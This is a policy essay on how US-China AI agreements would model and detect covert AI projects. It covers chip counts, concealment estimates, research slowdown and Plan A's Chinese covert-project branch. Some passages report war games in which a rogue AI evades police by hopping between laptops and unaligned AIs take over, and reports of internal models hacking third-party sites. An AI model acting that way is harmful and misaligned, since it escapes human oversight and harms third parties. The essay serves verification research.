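# Secret AI projects by the United States and China: how agreements model the risk and what would detect them

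## What a covert AI project is and why agreements depend on detecting one

A covert AI project is AI development that a government runs or permits but hides from the other parties to an agreement, or from a rival if there is no agreement. The subject comes up mostly in discussions of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because people in both countries have begun to talk about slowing or limiting the most advanced systems. Such a limit lasts only while each side believes the other is keeping to it.

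Suppose two rivals agree to cap the computing capacity, or compute, that each may spend on training new AI models. Each owns ten million advanced chips and can account for 95 percent of the other's, so half a million chips on each side are unaccounted for. Neither government can tell whether the other's missing chips were lost in shipping, are sitting broken in a warehouse, or are running day and night in a tunnel.

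The importance of 500,000 hidden chips depends on how the other 9.5 million are used. If all of those worked on frontier training, the secret project would have one nineteenth as many chips as the open effort. If the agreement let the open sites spend only a tenth of their capacity on frontier training, the open effort would have the equivalent of 950,000 chips, and a secret team whose methods were about twice as efficient would match it. Stricter limits on open work therefore have the drawback of making a secret project with the same number of chips relatively stronger.

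Suppose a government would gain G from a secret AI project that goes undiscovered and lose L if the project is discovered. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance that the other side finds the project in time exceeds G / (G + L). That threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, but 90% if the government expects a lasting military and economic lead worth nine times the penalty. Nobody knows G or L for advanced AI, so the formula yields no actual threshold, but it explains why people who expect AI to decide the balance of power want far stricter checks than people who expect an ordinary technology. The timing matters because once the project has succeeded, there may be nothing left to enforce.

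Even an honest government may start its own secret project as insurance, or refuse to sign an agreement, if it cannot rule out a secret project by its rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the current talks, gave that reason in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark but urges both governments to discuss slowing down anyway.

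### Three forms

The simplest kind of covert AI project is a state programme that breaks an agreement. A government agrees to a limit, reports most of its chips, and keeps a team working at an unreported site. The other parties can call this a violation if they find it.

A state can also run a secret programme where no agreement exists. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from its enemies and from its Soviet ally, and broke no treaty in doing so. Any secret American or Chinese AI programme running today would also be operating without an agreement in place. It would still matter to a later agreement, because a country that already has a hidden site when it signs needs only to leave it off the list of sites it declares.

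A covert project can also be a company's undisclosed work that its government tolerates or does not know about. If the government does not know, the word "covert" fits only loosely, since the state is hiding nothing. But a rival state can hardly tell the two cases apart, and would have little reason to believe a government that said it did not know.

Either government could quite plausibly be unaware of a secret AI project in its own country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, found that no American agency is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the most expertise, but its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary and it does not control releases. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release,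 but officials would learn little from such a review about a model that a company keeps for its own use. According to the same analysis, China has many agencies with a stake in the matter but none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

According to the Center for American Progress, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third parties' sites. The companies chose to report those incidents, and outsiders cannot know how much other internal work has gone unreported. Neither case suggests that the US government was hiding anything.

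### What a project needs

A covert project needs chips, electricity to run them, algorithms, model weights and skilled people. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to count than others.

Chips are the easiest part of a covert project to detect. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, so a newer chip with two and a half times that capacity counts as 2.5 H100e. Only a few firms can make such chips, and their production and sales leave records. The chips also need a large electricity supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them can draw 350 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the former White House official R. David Edelman said that people now describe data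 centres by their power, such as 50 megawatts, 100 megawatts or a gigawatt, rather than by their number of chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so power use gives only a rough estimate of H100e, but a project of this size is hard to run without leaving some trace.

Even so, a chip count can miss some chips, and news from November 2026 suggests two ways this could happen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that month that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own chip supply. He thought the Chinese effort was "probably many years behind", but Nvidia's sales records will not include any chips that Chinese factories make. The same article describes new US restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips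 in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A count of the chips inside a country does not include those its customers rent abroad.

Algorithms are much harder to track, because a new method may fit on a few pages or in one engineer's head. Better methods produce the same AI capability with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient over a year, a team with 100,000 H100e can do at the end of the year what would have taken 300,000 H100e at the start. A shortage of chips can also push developers to look for better methods. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said on the podcast that American export controls were slowing Chinese labs by limiting their compute, while Edelman noted that chip restrictions had helped force Chinese developers to work on efficiency. A chip count alone may therefore understate what a project with few chips can do.

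Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stolen weights would spare a secret project most of the cost of training. Many Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private. A project without the weights of a stronger model can still try distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. White House officials accused Chinese companies of doing this after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Distillation requires access to the stronger model and usually produces a weaker one, but it can save a good deal of compute.

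Researchers who join a secret programme also leave traces, because they stop publishing, change address and sometimes talk. But a project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. The Center for American Progress uses the term recursive self-improvement for a model's ability to improve itself autonomously, and reports that one leading lab says models are already helping to automate the development of their successors. In the extreme version, called an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster.

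If the first doubling of a project's research ability took six months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within a year. A real project would hit limits well before that, because experiments use chips and training runs take time. How soon it would hit them is disputed, and the answer matters a lot for detection. If research continues to need a lot of compute, a small hidden site will fall behind, and the number of chips is a fair guide to the danger. But if better ideas can largely substitute for chips, a site that inspectors miss for a few months might be enough to pose that danger.

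### Equal duties and symmetric modelling

An agreement has equal duties when its rules and inspections apply to both countries in the same way. For example, each country reports its chips and admits the other's inspectors. Symmetric modelling means that the analysts behind the agreement assess how each country might cheat, using the same questions and the same standard of suspicion. They ask how many chips each government could hide, who would staff the site, and what would reveal it.

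A proposal can easily place duties on both countries without modelling how each might cheat. The most detailed published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives both countries broadly equal duties but analyses cheating mainly as something China would do. Shorter pieces do the same. For example, the Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, but when it considers what would happen if only one side complied, it works through only the case in which the United States publishes and China holds back.

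Chinese analysts would probably start with American companies, since the same report suggests that Beijing sees the greatest risk of an uncontrollable model in an American lab rushing under pressure from competitors and investors. In a post widely read as a signal of China's terms for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies. According to the report, the United States had already mostly met that condition, because its government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. That seems too generous, because the federal framework for reviewing models was secret, so Chinese officials could not check whether companies were complying with it.

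If an agreement models the risk from only one country, inspectors learn to look for only that country's way of hiding a project. A search focused on smuggled chips might find a Chinese project but miss an American one that bought its chips legally and is hidden in a classified budget.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No agreement limits how much AI the United States or China may develop, or requires either to report its chips. There are only talks and a few statements of principle.

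The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, but President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI.

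Talks resumed in September as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the latest trade round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced two commitments: a standing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The Trump administration uses "super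 intelligence" for AI in general. The September texts contain no commitment about superintelligence in the technical sense, which is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The incident channel could help in an emergency, but it would do little to expose a secret project because it depends on the side with the problem reporting it. A government whose hidden model escaped its control would have to choose between warning its rival and keeping the secret. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

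Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump spoke against global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice. The agreement concerns the use of AI, so a country could fully comply with it while training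 any model it liked in secret.

On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still listed the dialogue's November session as scheduled. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

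Unofficial talks have a longer record. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, and each side has issued research reports and three reports on terminology. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that the wider series of such meetings between Chinese and American experts has covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. The work on terminology matters because two governments could hardly inspect each other's "frontier training" before agreeing on what the term covers.

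Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, says that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, that verification is difficult, and that trust is low, so Sun would start with less sensitive subjects. Asia Society likewise expects one or two years of work to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, probably beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, rather than a single arms-control treaty. On that timetable, any search for each other's hidden chips would come much later.

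## Equal duties and unequal suspicion in published plans

The United States and China have agreed on little more than a dialogue and an incident channel, but private researchers have published far more ambitious plans. Some of these plans would bind both countries to the same rules, though fewer work out how each country might break them.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A tells a year-by-year story from the present to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements explaining the details. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence by ten years; AI companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. The group was still correcting the scenario in late September, according to the company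 blog Timewell (2026), so quoted figures can differ by version.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal that begins with chips. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some passages of the scenario but speaks only for himself there. The two governments would order the few firms that design and make advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, to supply only licensed customers, and each could send inspectors to check. They would also track down existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The authors expect the search to find about 98.5 percent of these existing chips.

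The chips would then go to declared data centres, and each country's auditors could visit the sites in the other country. Monitoring equipment there would show both governments what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks this equipment is one or two years from being ready. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that a deal could start without it, because inspectors could touch the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off. That would be expensive, because the chips would stop serving customers while engineers spent perhaps 6 to 18 months building monitored sites.

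Once each side can see what the other is doing, AI development continues under a limit on capability. From the early 2030s, existing American and Chinese companies train stronger models at the monitored sites, and the two governments raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. The authors believe that guards, slow data connections and constant monitoring could contain AI systems of that level, though not superintelligence. During the pause, those systems would work on making stronger AI safe.

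Alexander describes a single ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, but Kokotajlo describes a looser arrangement. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them, and the basic agreement would be to let the other country see what those companies are doing. If a Chinese company started work on AI that keeps learning on the job, a method that might defeat existing safety techniques, and the Chinese regulator approved it, American officials would find out, object, and perhaps threaten tariffs. They would destroy Chinese compute, the plan's last resort, only in an extreme case. If the deal works this way, a hidden site is a worse breach than a reckless experiment at a declared one, because the other side cannot bargain over a site it does not know about.

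The same rules would also burden the two countries unequally. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some capability scale, the best Chinese model scores 80, and both governments agree on a ceiling of 100. American developers must stop at once, while Chinese developers can improve by another 20 points. They would probably do so quickly, because the plan also requires frontier training sites to publish their methods. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Kokotajlo thinks the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout.

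A ceiling holds back the leader first, so by the plan's own account the United States may have the stronger motive to secretly exceed it. Alexander writes that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal because it is ahead. It seems to follow that American cheating deserves at least as much study as Chinese cheating, though neither of them draws that conclusion.

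### Why the cheat in the story is Chinese

The main reason is that, as Alexander openly states, America "makes only good choices" in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally, "including trying to thwart America when incentivized to do so". Kokotajlo gave the same account on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, saying that the scenario assumes the government follows the group's recommendations.

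If the United States is assumed to keep the agreement, China is the only one of the two founding parties that could break it, so one of the scenario's side branches is called "Chinese Covert Project". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group had imagined the Chinese Communist Party building a secret site beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how much power it would need and how smuggled chips would reach it. "That's the type of defection that we're most thinking about," Kokotajlo said. The supplement on covert projects likewise estimates how many chips a Chinese effort could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence.

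Kokotajlo's group has considered American cheating. It has run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems and do what they think those actors would really do. Three or four games ended in much the same way. Most of the world had shut down its AI and was working out how to restart it slowly, "the US and/or China" had a covert project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops to avoid the police. The players ran out of time before they could see who would win. So few games are weak evidence of how likely this is, and it is also unclear from Kokotajlo's wording how many of the secret projects were American. But the players evidently thought that governments might join an international shutdown and cheat on it.

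Kokotajlo also described an open American breakout. A new president who favours AI takes office some years into the deal, and American companies say they have found a safe way to build superintelligence. The companies start letting AI systems improve themselves at the monitored sites. Other governments can see this, but they are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies by destroying the compute, so the United States goes ahead. In roughly two war games, a new administration abandoned the limits, and AI systems that nobody had aligned with human aims took over.

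The plan also addresses secrecy inside American companies. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises its early recommendation to limit the gap between the AI that a company's employees can use and the AI that everyone else can use. A company that followed this rule could not keep a much stronger model to itself for long. The rule would be a weak check on a secret government programme, because such a programme has no public product to compare with.

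A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement wrote that the scenario also covers American politics in more detail than Chinese politics. It gives the president, Congress and the heads of several AI companies their own motives, but treats "China" as a single actor whose interests are those of the whole country. The commenter argued that Xi Jinping and the people around him might reject a deal that made ordinary Chinese citizens rich but reduced their own power. Someone argued in reply that these leaders' alternative was to lose the race to the United States, which would put them in much more danger.

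This imbalance has an odd effect on the analysis of cheating, which models a covert project in China but has less information about China than about the United States. The descriptions of the American actors are detailed enough to ask which of them might run a secret project and who in Washington would know about it.

### Agreements and deterrence without a favoured side

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a draft treaty in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition, but the duties would apply to every party. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s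 would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. The parties would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The two numbers fit together fairly well. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit. Half a million could reach it in under an hour and a half if they all worked on the same run without losses. Neither the United States nor China would therefore need a very large secret site to break this treaty.

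Kokotajlo thinks a secret project is more dangerous under a shutdown of this kind than under Plan A. If the declared sites are still making progress, the governments can set a pace that keeps those sites ahead of any secret team. The pace should not be too fast, because the secret team is probably stealing their results. If the declared sites have stopped, even a slow secret project will eventually pass them.

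Another commenter on LessWrong disagreed and argued for going further by dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. Hidden chips would then wear out after about five years with no replacements, and a secret project that did produce a very capable AI would have no large data centres or robot factories to use it on. Under Plan A, the cheater's country would have plenty of both. The dispute is mainly about what a government, whichever it is, could do with a slightly better AI system.

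*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, sets out far fewer shared duties. It relies mainly on deterrence, meaning that a state that tries to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Much of its other advice is for the United States, such as making more chips at home. But the paper applies the threat of sabotage to American projects too, and warns that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm China and provoke a hostile response. In that respect it is more even-handed than Plan A, although it would require less of either government.

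### Plans for an American lead

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) justifies the recommendation by describing China's efforts to dominate future technologies. The recommendation was public, and a programme that Congress debates and funds openly would not be covert. But a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the programme would be secret, as the original Manhattan Project was.

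*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a partly redacted report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, discusses what a US project to build superintelligence would require and how it might secure a lasting lead over the Chinese Communist Party. It has chapters on who would own, fund and command the project. Much of the rest is about keeping China out, with chapters on physical security, chip supply chains, staff, cyberattacks, counterintelligence and "emissions security", which means preventing equipment from leaking information through the signals it gives off.

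There are good reasons to protect a powerful AI system from theft, and Plan A also calls for sites that even a foreign state could not steal from. The difference is that Plan A lets that state's auditors in. Beijing would struggle to distinguish a site with Gladstone's protections and no auditors from a covert project. If the United States built such a site before negotiating, it would have to open the site to auditors or explain why the site was not on its list.

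Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI systems to have transformed the world. The first describes what happens if America successfully defends its position, and the essay sets out what the country needs to stay ahead, most importantly export controls on chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have come close to American models only through talent, loopholes in those controls, and large-scale distillation of American models.

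If this is accurate, it gives some grounds for suspecting China, because a covert Chinese project would also get its chips through loopholes and smuggling. But Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. Its essay is also an argument for winning a race, so it hardly addresses what would assure China about American behaviour. The same is true of Gladstone's report and the commission's recommendation, and none of the three proposes an agreement that the United States could break.

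### What Chinese texts object to

Chinese officials have objected more to American exclusion than to American secrecy. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. This September CCTV demanded that Washington first show that its rules bind American companies. That comes closer to a worry about hidden work, but CCTV was questioning whether the rules work and did not accuse the US government of running a secret programme.

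A secret American project would be an extreme form of the exclusion that these texts describe. Kokotajlo says more bluntly than the Chinese statements do that people in China and other countries "should be terrified" of the United States getting superintelligence under race conditions. Kokotajlo expects Chinese leaders to conclude eventually that they cannot accept even six months in which only the United States has it. If so, they would surely ask what American agencies and companies were doing at sites that China could not inspect.

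Friedman doubts that fear would lead Beijing to Plan A. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI developed under a system that exposes sensitive research and limits the Party's discretion. On that view, foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be a drawback whether or not America cheated. A model of American cheating would still help Chinese leaders judge what they would get in return.

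### Whether one-sided analysis is justified

The best defence of Plan A's approach is that it is advice to Washington. People who advise a president to sign and keep an agreement will naturally describe what happens if the president does so. They have no similar influence over China, so they must consider what China would do if it followed its own interests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group's main recommendations are meant as advice, and that nearly everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments carried them out.

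There is also a practical reason to begin with China. Americans who oppose a deal usually say China would cheat, so a plan that could not answer them would have little chance in Washington. Kokotajlo said the group spent a lot of time on secret projects because many people in policy and national security worry about them. Smuggling partly justifies their worry. Because of it, Kokotajlo said, even the Chinese government might at some point not know where all the chips in China are.

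The central result, that a small hidden site falls behind for lack of compute, applies to Chinese and American projects alike, but it covers only a project's speed once its size is known. The share of chips that a country can hide, and the chance that its rival finds them, depend on the country's chip supply, its secrecy laws and the rival's spies. A calculation based on chips smuggled into China therefore can't be used to estimate either figure for the United States.

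The plan's standard, according to Alexander, is that the deal should be worth having even for a country that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. To apply that standard, China needs an estimate of how large an American project could get before anyone in Beijing noticed, and it cannot get one by assuming that America makes only good choices. Without that estimate, the plan shows at most that the deal is safe for the United States.

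An honest American president would need the same estimate. To convince Beijing, officials would have to know which sites looked suspicious, which purchase records could clear them, and how much access Chinese inspectors would want. Kokotajlo argues that if Beijing wanted a deal but could not find its smuggled chips, Washington would assume they were in a secret project, and the deal might fail even though both sides wanted it. Chips that the US government could not account for, or would not discuss, could ruin a deal in the same way.

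The agreement starts in 2029 and also has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Advice that one president accepts does not bind the next, and the plan's own war games include administrations that drop the limits. According to Friedman, the plan's own estimate is a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman adds that a president cannot simply command private laboratories, Congress, the courts and the states. China would therefore learn only part of what it needed to know about the United States from a White House promise, even on the day it was made.

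In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that both countries would always have an incentive to cheat, because each could gain power from an AI system stronger than the two would agree to allow. Greater fear of AI would not remove the incentive, since the two governments would agree on a lower ceiling and then be tempted to exceed it. Someone replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. That is true, but it is a reason to hope that both countries will comply, and it doesn't justify assuming that one will while doubting that the other will.

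The authors have partly accepted a related criticism. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry between the two countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario was "too DC-brained", because it assumed that the United States could not regulate its companies until it had a verified deal with China. He would now have the United States regulate first and then ask China to match it, partly because Chinese officials would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already made a sacrifice.

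That would be a better opening than the one in the scenario, and it would partly meet CCTV's demand. It would give China evidence about the companies and data centres that American regulators supervise, but it would not help China judge whether there were others. The group has asked outside researchers to improve its modelling of covert projects, a subject on which its members disagreed. Modelling a covert American project would be an obvious place to start.

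## How Plan A models a Chinese covert project

Plan A models a secret Chinese project by estimating how many chips China could hide before the deal, how fast a team could do research on them, what methods and model weights would reach that team from outside, and whether the United States would find the project. Together, these estimates give a date for superintelligence. An analyst could make the same estimates for an American project, so it helps to know which of them affect the result most.

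### Chips hidden before the deal

Plan A assumes that the Chinese government starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the US government is equally competent at carrying out the plan's chip-tracking policies. On those assumptions, it estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the estimate with a median of 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

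Plan A puts the world total at roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. On that total, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median of 0.75 percent is about 1.5 million. The conversion is approximate because the world would have more chips by the time the deal took effect.

The median estimate of how many chips China could gather does not account for the chance that the United States finds them. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard, and American officials might strongly suspect a project for years without meeting it. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the team has only about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. That is plausible, given that *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025.

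Alexander's figure in *Introducing Plan A* looks similar, but it is a share of China's own chips. The search would find 98.5 percent of them, so up to 1.5 percent would stay hidden. If China owned 20 million H100e, a tenth of the world total, it could hide 300,000. Misreading the figure as 1.5 percent of the world's chips would give 3 million. In the same example, the supplement's median of 1.5 million would be 7.5 percent of China's chips, so the two estimates imply quite different amounts of successful cheating.

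A third figure, from a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, is that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1 percent would be about 2 million H100e, but much of that presumably belongs to universities and ordinary companies around the world, so it is not an estimate of what China could hide.

### Research speed on the hidden chips

AI researchers use chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that come up with ideas. A team with fewer chips does less of both. Plan A estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is smaller than the cut, probably because a team that is short of chips chooses its experiments more carefully and because some ideas don't need large experiments.

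To apply the estimate to other gaps, one can treat it as a power law:

slowdown = (compute gap)^0.78

The exponent is 0.78 because the model assumes that a tenfold compute gap slows research about sixfold, and 10^0.78 is about 6. When a reader asked why the hidden team would be so slow, the AI Futures Project compared the team's 500,000 H100e with the 200 million in the world, about half of which would be doing AI research. That is a 200-fold gap, and 200^0.78 is about 62, so the hidden team would take about 62 years to do a year of the world's AI research. Using the AI Futures Project's interval to set the exponent gives a range of 18 to 120 years.

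This goes well beyond what Plan A estimates. A 200-fold gap is larger than two successive tenfold cuts, and the second cut might slow research more or less than the first. The calculation also leaves out algorithms that leak to the hidden team.

The comparison with 100 million H100e also overstates the rest of the world's effective capacity, because those chips would belong to many companies that duplicate each other's work and keep their best results to themselves. It makes more sense to compare the hidden team with the company that would otherwise have reached superintelligence first. If that company had 20 million H100e (an assumed figure), it would have 40 times as many chips as the hidden team, and the slowdown would be about 18-fold.

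Plan A's own estimate for this comparison appears in a reply under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), a survey of objections to the scenario. The estimate is that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal, even if China prepared its diversion well. Under the power law, that gives a slowdown factor of about 14, with a range of 6 to 22.

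The slowdown changes a lot with the number of hidden chips:

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Slowdown against all AI research (100 million) | Slowdown against one leading project (20 million, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 126 | 36 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 | 4.6 |

These figures assume that the chips last longer than the roughly five years a LessWrong commenter expected. Even if only a tenth failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 174,000 after ten years. To replace the failed chips, the team would have to keep smuggling after the deal began, when inspectors would be watching the factories.

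### From a slowdown to a date

The reader who questioned the hidden team's speed had good reason to ask why it would need more than ten years to finish what looks like one year of work. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect early in 2030. In the alternative where the two countries race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, so the hidden team seems to be about a year away from it when the pause begins. Yet the reader inferred from the branch that the team would need until about 2043 to build what the group calls TED-AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, and until about 2044 to build superintelligence.

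Plan A attributes the covert project's slow progress mainly to limited compute, and the power law partly supports this. A team that is 14 times slower would need 14 years to do one year's work and would finish in 2044. The close match is partly luck, since the full model has many more parts than one exponent. The 14-year estimate is also consistent with Alexander's statement that the hidden team would need "somewhere north of a decade".

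Other reasonable inputs give very different dates. The covert team reaches superintelligence in 2048 with the 40-fold gap, and in about 2092 with the 200-fold gap. If the team has the authors' median of 1.5 million H100e and the leading project would have had 20 million, superintelligence arrives in mid-2037, before the declared sites are ready for it in 2040. The branch therefore assumes a team with rather fewer chips than the authors think China could probably gather. That choice may be justified because a larger stock would be easier to find, but the reassuring date depends a good deal on it.

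The assumption that one year of work remains is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, have given median estimates of 1.5 and 2 years for the time from an automated coder (an AI that can do all of a leading lab's coding) to superintelligence. If the hidden team had two years of work left, all the waiting times would double.

A count of calculations also suggests that a hidden site could supply the raw computing power for superintelligence within the life of the deal, provided its researchers knew how to use it. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, the leading company in *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario, used 4 × 10^28 calculations to produce a superintelligent system called Agent-5. Running at 30 percent of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s would do that many in about eight and a half years, and 1.5 million would need less than three. A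 real team would make mistakes and need longer.

AI progress could speed up even in a project with few chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models AI systems improving their own software while the compute for experiments stays constant. Whether progress then speeds up or fizzles out depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

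Suppose progress speeds up, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, and a leading company would finish the whole series in a year. Its first doubling would take six months. For a team 14 times slower, the first doubling would take seven years, the second three and a half, and the third less than two. The team would make little progress for most of the 14 years and then finish quickly. Outside help that replaced the first doubling would save seven years, half the total.

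### Methods that leak in

Methods are harder to contain than chips, and Plan A would even require the frontier sites to publish theirs, a requirement that critics dispute. Plan A acknowledges that if someone discovered a new paradigm, any covert project would get it immediately and nobody could take it back.

Plan A would let AI improve mainly through more compute at the declared sites, while regulators hold back algorithmic progress. Regulators would also steer companies towards methods that a small team could not easily use, such as those that work only at very large scale, or that depend on huge collections of training tasks or on software and chips designed together. New architectures and better ways of training, however, would spread easily.

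This policy might work well if most progress depended on scale. One LessWrong commenter estimated that about 90 percent does. Another thought that regulators could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would move too slowly and miss too much. That commenter had more faith in their ability to control physical things such as chips and factories.

A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), converted better methods into extra compute and called the result "effective compute". The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how much leaked methods could help the hidden site. Suppose methods would become three times as efficient every year without regulation, and regulation halves the pace, so that this takes two years. After ten years, they would be 243 times as efficient. If all of this progress carried over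 to the hidden site, its 500,000 H100e would be equivalent to about 120 million H100e running the old methods, which is more than the whole world was using for AI research in early 2029. If only a tenth of the progress carried over, counted in doublings, the site would have the equivalent of about 870,000 H100e.

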